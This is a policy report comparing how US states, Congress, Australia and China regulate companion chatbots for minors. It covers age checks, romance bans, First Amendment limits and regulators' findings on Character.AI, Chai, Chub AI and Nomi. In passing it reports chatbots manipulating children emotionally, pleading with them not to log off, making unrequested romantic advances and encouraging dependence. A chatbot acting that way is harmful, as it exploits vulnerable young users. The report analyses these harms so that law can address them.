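Georgia also requires age estimation, but only in proportion to the risk that a minor could reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. An erotic companion would need a serious check, while a homework helper that can't write erotica might need none. This approach does less to keep minors away from romantic content, which an operator can offer without any explicit feature.

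### A 16-year-old asks for a boyfriend

Suppose a 16-year-old girl asks a general-purpose chatbot to act as her boyfriend. She wants affectionate messages and nothing sexual.

In December 2026, California law allows a companion chatbot to agree to a romance with a child. If the operator knows the user's age, it must tell the child that they are talking to AI and remind them to take breaks. From July 2027, SB 1119 requires the operator to take reasonable measures to make the chatbot decline. A single affectionate reply would not necessarily break the law, because the measures don't have to work every time. Parents can change the default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, but they can't give permission for the romance.

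If a girl set up her phone with an adult's birth date, the chatbot may play her boyfriend unless the operator has clear evidence that she is younger. A message saying that she is in tenth grade might count as such evidence.

From January 2027, a chatbot in New York must refuse a girl's request to play her boyfriend, because a boyfriend plainly has a personal relationship with the user. It must also refuse the same request from a 40-year-old man until he proves his age. If a permitted face scan mistakes the girl for an adult, the operator may let the chatbot play the role.

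Connecticut's law may already prevent operators from offering a general-purpose chatbot to a child. The law applies to any chatbot that simulates human conversation, and a general-purpose chatbot will readily discuss anxiety or depression. If a court treated that as offering mental health services, the operator could not offer the chatbot to a child, whatever the child asked for.

Colorado requires operators to estimate a user's age even if the user never mentions it. For minors, most of the state laws require measures against explicit content and emotional manipulation. If Colorado's rules go no further, a chatbot playing a girl's boyfriend might be allowed to send her kind messages at her request, but might break the law by begging her not to log off. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes, however, that some states' rules target simulated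 romance with children.

In Georgia, the rules that apply to a 16-year-old user depend first on whether the chatbot can write erotica. If it can, the operator has reason to estimate her age, even if she hasn't asked for any. Otherwise, the operator may not have to check her age and may never learn that she is 16.

An operator could write separate rules for each state, but it would have to know where each user is. Applying the strictest romance rule to minors everywhere may be cheaper. OpenAI's rules for teenagers already bar romantic role-play, so the girl's request should fail on ChatGPT in every state if she has given her true age.

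### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act would ban minors from companion chatbots nationwide. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously at the end of April 2026. Representatives Blake Moore and Valerie Foushee introduced a House version on 30 April. The table compares Hawley's substitute text in the Senate with the House bill, both titled *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026).

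| | Senate text | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a chatbot a companion | It simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction, by showing affection, responding to emotional disclosures or presenting itself as a character or sentient being | It gives human-like replies and its design encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, companionship, therapy or other emotional interaction |
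| Whose age the operator must verify | Everyone who uses a companion | Everyone who uses any chatbot |
| Sexual offence | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or erotically describes it to them | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that poses a risk of encouraging minors to engage in, describe or simulate such conduct |
| Mental state for the offence | Knowing or reckless | Knowing or reckless |
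| Maximum fine per offence | $250,000 | $100,000 |

*Both versions exempt chatbots that can't respond outside a narrow purpose. The table leaves out the offences concerning suicide and violence.*

Neither version accepts a typed birth date as proof of age. On the day the act took effect, which the Senate text sets at 180 days after enactment, operators would have to freeze existing accounts until users verified their ages. The House bill would freeze every chatbot account, including those of adults who use a chatbot only for spreadsheets. The Senate text would freeze only companion chatbot accounts, and would add a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for each breach of the age-check rules or the ban.

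The Senate bill's definition may not narrow its scope by much. A general-purpose chatbot that has played a girl's boyfriend for a week has probably simulated a lasting relationship, so its operator would have to verify every user's age or reliably stop the model from taking such roles. Under the House bill, the operator would have to verify her age anyway, but it could argue that its chatbot's design doesn't encourage companionship.

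The Senate version of the sexual offence is better drafted. The word "erotically" leaves room for a factual answer about contraception, and the offence covers only people who make a chatbot publicly available. The House bill also covers people who design or develop one, and it requires only a "risk" of encouraging the conduct. A developer who publishes an open-weight model knows some risk exists, so the House wording could expose the developer to prosecution for what strangers do with the model.

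### The CHATBOT Act and the state of play in Congress

The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced on 28 April 2026 as the U.S. Senate's *S. 4407* (2026), is less restrictive. Parents would oversee their children's use through "family accounts", and teenagers would need their parents' consent to use a chatbot. Companies would have to start with the most protective settings and make reasonable efforts to keep obscene content from minors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

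The committee's summary mentions no ban on romance. If the girl's parents consented to her using the chatbot, it could apparently act as her boyfriend unless they had a setting to block this and turned it on.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) dates the vote to 5 August and reports that a bill requiring age checks on pornography websites stalled at the same meeting for lack of a quorum. The Miami Herald reports that Cruz also voted for the GUARD Act, so the two chatbot bills are not strictly rivals.

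In June, the House passed a wider package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The package includes a chatbot bill, the SAFE BOTS Act. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a competing Senate measure as an obstacle. Neither the GUARD Act nor the CHATBOT Act appears to have passed the full Senate. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

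### The Federal Trade Commission and the threat to state laws

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies without a new law from Congress. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they tested their companion chatbots, made money from them and reduced harm to children, ZwillGen reports. The answers could show whether companies reward their models for keeping minors in conversation, which outside testers can only infer. It is unclear whether the Commission has published any findings or acted on the answers.

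Levy (2026) notes in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. However, MultiState reports that his executive order on a national AI framework asked Congress not to override state laws protecting children, and credits this exception with encouraging both Republican and Democratic states to pass chatbot laws.

It is unclear how far that exception extends, because some of these laws also restrict adults. New York would withhold a romantic chatbot from an adult who refuses an age check. A company could argue that this part of the law is ordinary AI regulation, but New York could reply that it can't protect minors without finding out which users are minors.

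MultiState also warns that the GUARD Act might override state laws. The Senate text, however, would preserve any state law that is at least as protective of users. New York could probably keep its rules under that clause. SB 1119 is harder to classify because it lets minors use companions under certain conditions, while the GUARD Act would bar minors from using them.

### What *Paxton* decided about age checks

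Any law that makes adults prove their age before reading something raises a First Amendment question, because the amendment protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* that requires age verification on commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors.

The Court held by six votes to three that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to see it, and may enforce this by ordinary means such as asking for proof of age. It considered the burden on adults incidental, so the law needs to meet only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to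 show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

*Paxton* is good support for age checks on an erotica mode or a site that sells sexual role-play with pictures, but much weaker support for a ban on romance. Texas could keep pornography from minors because they have no right to it, but they have a right to read love stories. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that is unprotected only for children. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that a critic of the lawsuits against chatbot companies makes the same comparison.

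The Texas law also fits general-purpose chatbots poorly. A court can ask whether a third of a website's material is sexual, but a chatbot has no stock of material to measure, and most of what it writes is suitable for minors. The House version of the GUARD Act would make every user prove their age because a few might ask for erotica, which would burden far more lawful speech than the Texas law did.

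A state can reply that it is regulating a product, not a message. The Florida judge in the Garcia case was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. The product argument works fairly well for limits on notifications, memory and session length. It works less well for a rule against "expressing or simulating romantic interest", because checking whether a chatbot has broken that rule requires reading what it wrote. A court might still think it important that a chatbot, unlike a novel, can address its user by name and ask why they were away yesterday.

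Supporters of regulation read *Paxton* more broadly. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* argues that a state may restrict the digital version of any product it may restrict offline, whether or not the product is obscene. That principle is sound where an offline restriction exists, but no state has one that bars teenagers from romance novels.

Lower courts have already backed restrictions on more than pornography. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose area includes Ohio and Tennessee, ruled for Ohio on its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, call the decision a moral panic and say they had warned that courts would apply *Paxton* more widely. FIRE, a free speech group, points instead to social media laws that other courts have blocked. A chatbot law could therefore survive in one part of the country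 and fail in another until the Supreme Court takes a case.

### Lawsuits so far

No one appears to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court by early December 2026. The closest cases concern other laws. On 13 November, NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, sued New York over a law requiring warnings on websites (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). xAI has challenged Minnesota's ban on nudification tools (Washington Examiner, *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law*, 2026) and Colorado's law on discrimination by AI (Mealey's, *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*).

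Companies may be waiting to sue because the strictest rules have not started, but they don't have to wait for a penalty. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti*, a case about Tennessee's social media law, Batchelder (2026) wrote for the Sixth Circuit that unrecoverable compliance costs and lost speech are the kinds of harm that can justify an early injunction. A challenger would still have to persuade the court that the law is probably unconstitutional.

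New York's law seems the most likely to be challenged in court. It takes effect soonest, applies to adults whose age hasn't been checked, and bars chatbots from giving minors "personal opinions", which comes close to regulating ideas. Under both New York's law and SB 1119, if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives. A judge could therefore remove the rule on flattery but leave the rule on sexually explicit content.

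### Parental controls or bans

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, makes the fullest case against bans and universal age checks. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that parents can judge their child's maturity better than a legislature can. ITIF wants companies to offer controls over time, privacy, content and flattery. It also wants every operating system to include an optional "child flag" that a parent can set once, and every service with age-restricted content to check for the flag and block flagged users.

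Under this plan, adults don't have to prove their age, because the software treats anyone without a flag as an adult. ITIF thinks a ban would require checks on everyone and cut teenagers off from support at hours when no adult is available. It also objects that lawmakers can't define "sycophancy", since one user may see flattery where another sees courtesy, and that terms such as "harm" will lead companies to block useful conversations about health and sexuality.

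The privacy argument is strong, because a flag collects almost no data, whereas an age check may require a face scan or a passport. But the flag protects only children whose parents set it, so a child who buys a second-hand phone and sets it up alone would count as an adult. Children with inattentive parents would probably be the least protected, and some of them are likely to turn to a chatbot for affection.

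ITIF is also wary of giving parents too much information. It criticises the CHATBOT Act for having companies collect logs of children's conversations, because some parents don't have their child's interests at heart and older teenagers need privacy. This is a good objection, but it weakens ITIF's general claim that parents should decide.

Supporters of the bills want companies to bear the duty. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) backs New York's law because it bars operators from providing unsafe features and holds them accountable if they do. Alex Bores, who sponsored the law in the state Assembly, cited the death of Adam Raine, whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes Bores as saying "We cannot look New York parents in the eyes any longer" without taking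 children's safety seriously. According to the GUARD Act's findings, companions can manipulate emotions in ways that exploit a child's stage of development, which parents may not notice.

ITIF would leave much of the detail to industry standards and praises Meta and OpenAI for their measures. Meta's record weakens the case for this approach, since its written standards allowed romantic talk with children until a reporter asked about them. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) also reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their main products. Supporters of regulation can reasonably object to letting companies set their own standards.

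SB 1119 shows that a state can use parental controls without depending on every parent. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, calls it the country's most comprehensive set of protections for children using chatbots. A minor's account starts with push notifications off, persistent memory off or restricted, and time limits on. Only a linked parent can change those settings, so they stay in place if no parent links an account. Under ITIF's flag, by contrast, a child whose parent does nothing has an adult's access. SB 1119's rule on romantic interest applies whatever the parent chooses, which is harder to defend for a 17-year-old whose parents have thought about it and see no harm.

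## Australia and China: national rules for companion services

Australia and China both have national rules that cover private, text-only companion chatbots. Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover them, and the United States regulates them state by state. Australia's rules, in force since March 2026, use age checks and filters to keep sexually explicit content from minors but largely do not address romance. China forbids obscene content for everyone and appears to forbid virtual partners for minors.

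### How industry codes came to cover chatbots

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 lets industry associations draft their own codes for material unsuitable for children. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registers a code if it meets the legal requirements and can write a standard if it does not, according to eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*. In 2025 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered codes for search engines, hosting companies and internet providers, but eSafety said she wanted stronger industry commitments in the remaining six codes. She registered those on 9 September 2025, and they took effect on 9 March 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia Phase 2 Online Safety Codes registered by eSafety Commissioner* (2025).

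The codes avoid the gap in British law because the Australian act defines "material" broadly enough to include text. eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025) confirms that they apply to text-based companion chatbots.

### Which services must assess risk

Most companion apps fall under eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025). Its strictest rules for AI cover any service that lets people produce material using machine learning and can generate at least one of five restricted categories. The two sexual categories are "online pornography", which is mostly images and video, and "high-impact sexually explicit material", which describes sexual activity strongly enough to be classified as adults-only. The other three cover self-harm, graphic violence and instructions for violence.

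These rules apply based on what a service can do, so they also cover a general-purpose chatbot that can write explicit erotica. An operator can avoid them by adding controls that make the risk of restricted material "immaterial". The lighter rules for ordinary websites then apply.

Operators must assess each category separately and consider their users' ages, the number of children among them and the purpose of the service. The first assessment was due by 9 September 2026, six months after the start date. A service that exists mainly to generate one kind of restricted material skips the assessment for that category and goes straight into the highest tier.

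| Risk that minors will generate the material | Main duty |
|---|---|
| High (Tier 1) | Check age before giving access to the service or to the material |
| Moderate (Tier 2) | Either check age in the same way, or stop the service from generating the material and regularly test its models |
| Low (Tier 3) | No age check or output controls under these rules |

Each operator assesses its own risk, so a company that wants to avoid age checks has a reason to rate its risk moderate or low. The code requires the company to record its method and reasons. But eSafety can't require a company's first compliance report before March 2027, and after that it can ask for one only once a year.

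eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) requires social networks to make a similar assessment if they offer a companion feature. This duty does depend on the feature's design, which must simulate a personal relationship such as a friendship or romance. Websites that distribute AI models have much lighter duties. They must tell customers to obey Australian content law and act against those who don't, but they don't have to check the age of someone who downloads a model to run at home.

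### What counts as an age check

eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) uses the same four criteria for age checks as Ofcom. It also rejects self-declaration on its own, as well as terms of service that merely bar children. Its list of acceptable methods is more generous, however. Besides photo ID, facial age estimation and credit cards, it includes a parent's statement of the user's age and AI that estimates age from "relevant data inputs".

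Age prediction like OpenAI's could therefore qualify in Australia, although it is not on Ofcom's list. The operator would still have to show that its system was reasonable. Operators can also rely on an age signal from another company, but only if that company used an appropriate check. An age range based on the age a teenager entered when setting up a phone, as in California, would probably not be enough.

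The code requires age checks only where they are "technically feasible and reasonably practicable", and it allows for some users getting round them. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) states that adults can still access legal material and that no service has to demand government ID. A company that disobeys a formal direction to comply faces a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

### What four companies told the regulator

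On 16 October 2025, before the codes took effect, eSafety used a separate power to send legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, asking how they met the government's basic safety expectations. Companies that ignored the notices risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*.

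eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers July to September 2025. None of the four had a robust age check. They relied on self-declaration, app store ratings or both, and Apple's store enforced its ratings only on devices with parental controls switched on. Chai took no action even when it found users below its minimum age.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
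|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Checked users' messages for pornography | On all models | On some models | No | On half its models |
| Checked replies for pornography | On all relevant models | On all models it hosted itself | No | On some models |
| Later change in Australia | Added age checks and ended chat for minors | Ended free access | Withdrew | Promised further age checks |

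*Staff numbers are for 30 September 2025 and include contractors. Checks on messages and replies describe July to September 2025.*

Nomi had seven employees. Character.AI had far more safety staff, but that was still one person for every 540,000 of its roughly 20 million monthly users. The regulator implies in its text that Nomi did not check the replies of a third of its models for pornography, but gives the figure as two-thirds in its chart description. It adds in the text that the unchecked models included Nomi's main one.

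All the companies except Chub AI also used customers' conversations to tune their models. Unless a company removes sexual chats first, this can make a model produce more sexual content. Character.AI and Chai said they screened the conversations for pornography, while Nomi mentioned screening only for child abuse and self-harm.

eSafety did not test the companies' answers. An admission that a company had no filter is probably reliable, because the company had little to gain by inventing it. A claim to have filtered every reply is weaker evidence, especially from Character.AI, whose filters had failed repeatedly in ParentsTogether Action's test earlier that year.

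The regulator also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in 2026. It found that 8%, or about 200,000 children nationally, had ever used an AI companion, and 4% had used one in the previous four weeks. Among 13- to 17-year-olds who had used a companion or a general assistant, 4% said it had chatted with them about kissing or sex. This is more direct evidence about minors than Autonomy's survey of young adults, but the question doesn't distinguish erotic role-play from answers about sex education. Some teenagers may also not have wanted to tell a researcher about such chats.

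### Withdrawals and enforcement

Chub AI blocked all Australian visitors on 1 October 2025, according to eSafety's report. eSafety calls the block a positive development and presents it as a result of its notices, but it issued those notices two weeks after the block. Earlier contact with the regulator may explain the timing. Before the block, Chub AI had hidden its explicit characters from Australians, while showing some Australian visitors the message "Please use a VPN".

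Chai said it had offered no free access in Australia since 8 March 2026, the day before the codes took effect. Requiring a subscription probably deters many children, but it doesn't verify their age. Character.AI's changes go further, though they resemble those it had already announced for minors worldwide.

Australia has shown that it will act against a foreign AI company. The day before the Commissioner registered the six codes, her office took enforcement action against a British company over nudification services, according to AEI's *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots*. That action relied on an existing standard against illegal material. eSafety has named chatbots as one of its first priorities for 2026, but it is unclear whether it has yet issued a direction to a companion company under the new codes.

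### A new duty about emotional dependence

The codes would let an operator offer a 14-year-old a chatbot boyfriend, as long as the conversation never became explicit enough to be restricted. In October 2026, Australia's lower house tried to address this by amending a bill that creates a "digital duty of care", which requires companies to prevent foreseeable harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the amendment covers a chatbot that both simulates emotional intimacy and encourages a child to depend on it "in place of human relationships".

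Both conditions have to be met, so an affectionate chatbot might be allowed if it urged a girl to see her friends, but would not be if it told her it was the only person she needed. This rule is narrower than California's SB 1119, which targets romantic interest itself, but it better matches the pattern that worried the experts in Yu and colleagues' study. It would be harder to enforce, because the regulator would have to judge a whole relationship rather than a single reply. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that the amendment does not ban children from using chatbots.

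The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be a "wake up call" for Parliament. Critics called the plan an "Orwellian" system of censorship, according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’*. iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* reports that the regulator dismissed a similar objection. The censorship charge is weak as an objection to children losing access to chatbots, but stronger as an objection to a term like "emotional intimacy", which a cautious company might apply to any sympathetic reply.

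Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The opposition had said it would vote against the bill in the Senate, and it is unclear whether the chatbot amendment survived there. Some parts of the act already apply, including the Commissioner's power to issue removal and blocking notices for nudification apps and websites, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

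### China's Interim Measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI services on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft covered AI that imitates a human personality, way of thinking and style of communication, and interacts emotionally with people through text, images, sound or video. It applied to services offered to the public in China, but not to research, internal company tools or products available only abroad.

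This definition is based on emotional interaction, so it covers companions that never write anything sexual. The draft also banned content that promotes obscenity, whatever the user's age. Unlike an Australian operator, a Chinese operator therefore can't put erotica behind an age check.

The draft required operators to get a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. Operators also had to provide a minors' mode with time limits and reminders that the chatbot is not a person. Guardians could receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and prevent spending.

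The draft required operators to be able to recognise minors while protecting users' privacy, but did not prescribe a particular check. If the software flagged a user as a suspected minor, the operator had to switch the account to the minors' mode and offer a way to appeal. This approach resembles ChatGPT's age prediction and has the same weaknesses.

The final measures appear to date from April 2026 and to have taken effect on 15 July. The main change from the draft seems to be that operators may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, even if a parent agrees. Other emotional services still appear to require a guardian's consent, but only for children under 14. If so, the final text is stricter than the draft about romance and more lenient about other companionship for older teenagers.

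The final definition also seems narrower, because it appears to require sustained emotional interaction. That would exclude ordinary customer service, study aids and work assistants. General-purpose chatbots would be harder to classify because they can be both assistants and companions.

### Before a romantic role-play begins

Before a companion app in Australia offers romantic role-play, its operator must determine whether the service could generate restricted sexual material and how likely minors are to use it that way. If that risk is high, the operator must check the user's age, but it can wait until the role-play is about to become explicit. If the operator has reliably blocked explicit content, it can allow romantic role-play without an age check under Australia's codes.

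In China, an operator must have a way to recognise minors before starting a romantic role-play, since it apparently may not start one with a minor. It must also make clear that the partner is AI. During the role-play, it must keep looking for signs that the user is a minor and block obscene content, even for adults.

| What the user wants | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|
| An adult wants romance | Allowed | Allowed |
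| An adult wants explicit role-play | Allowed, after an age check if the risk to minors is high | Forbidden if obscene |
| A 16-year-old wants romance | Allowed under the codes | Apparently forbidden |
| A 16-year-old wants explicit role-play | Operators of high- and moderate-risk services must take steps to prevent it | Forbidden if obscene |

*The Australian column leaves out the amendment on emotional dependence, because its final status is unclear.*

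China's rule deals more directly with the unrequested advances that users of Replika and Character.AI described. Because it bars minors from having virtual partners, operators have to stop romantic conversation before it becomes sexual. The Australian codes allow romantic conversation but require operators to detect when it becomes explicit.

### What each design costs

Australia lets adults choose erotica and doesn't prescribe how they prove their age, but its system depends on small foreign companies doing careful work. A seven-person firm like Nomi has to assess its risk, buy or build an age check, test whether it works and protect the data. It may do this badly or withdraw from Australia, as Chub AI did. Withdrawal protects children who would have found the app by chance, but it also removes the service from adults.

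A fine of A$49.5 million would probably bankrupt a company of that size, but it would be difficult to collect from one with no Australian office or assets. The codes partly address this by also giving duties to app stores and search engines. Apple announced in February 2026 that it would tighten age checks for adults-only apps in Australia. One check by Apple is likely to be more reliable than dozens by small companies, though it only helps if the app is rated correctly, which Grok was not. It may also let some minors through, as facial age estimation did in the Australian trial.

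Chinese officials present the measures as a response to addiction, encouragement of self-harm and illegal content, which also worry regulators elsewhere. But the draft combined these protections with rules on political content. It banned material that the state considers harmful to national interests or social order, and required training data to reflect "core socialist values". Companies that make companion chatbots for adults therefore have to control what the chatbots say about politics as well as how they treat users.

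The draft also required operators to watch users for signs of distress or dependence, and to have a person take over in some cases where a user seemed at risk of self-harm. This could save a life, but it also means that software, and sometimes staff, must examine some of people's most private conversations. The draft required explicit consent before a company trained a model on these conversations, which is more protection than users got from the three companies in Australia that tuned their models on customers' chats. But this rule doesn't stop a company from monitoring the same conversations for political content.

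The protections for children don't depend on those political controls. California's SB 1119 will also restrict romantic chatbots for minors, but it doesn't require models to reflect official values. A country that adopted China's apparent ban on virtual partners for minors would still have to decide how to identify minors, but it could do that without monitoring every conversation.
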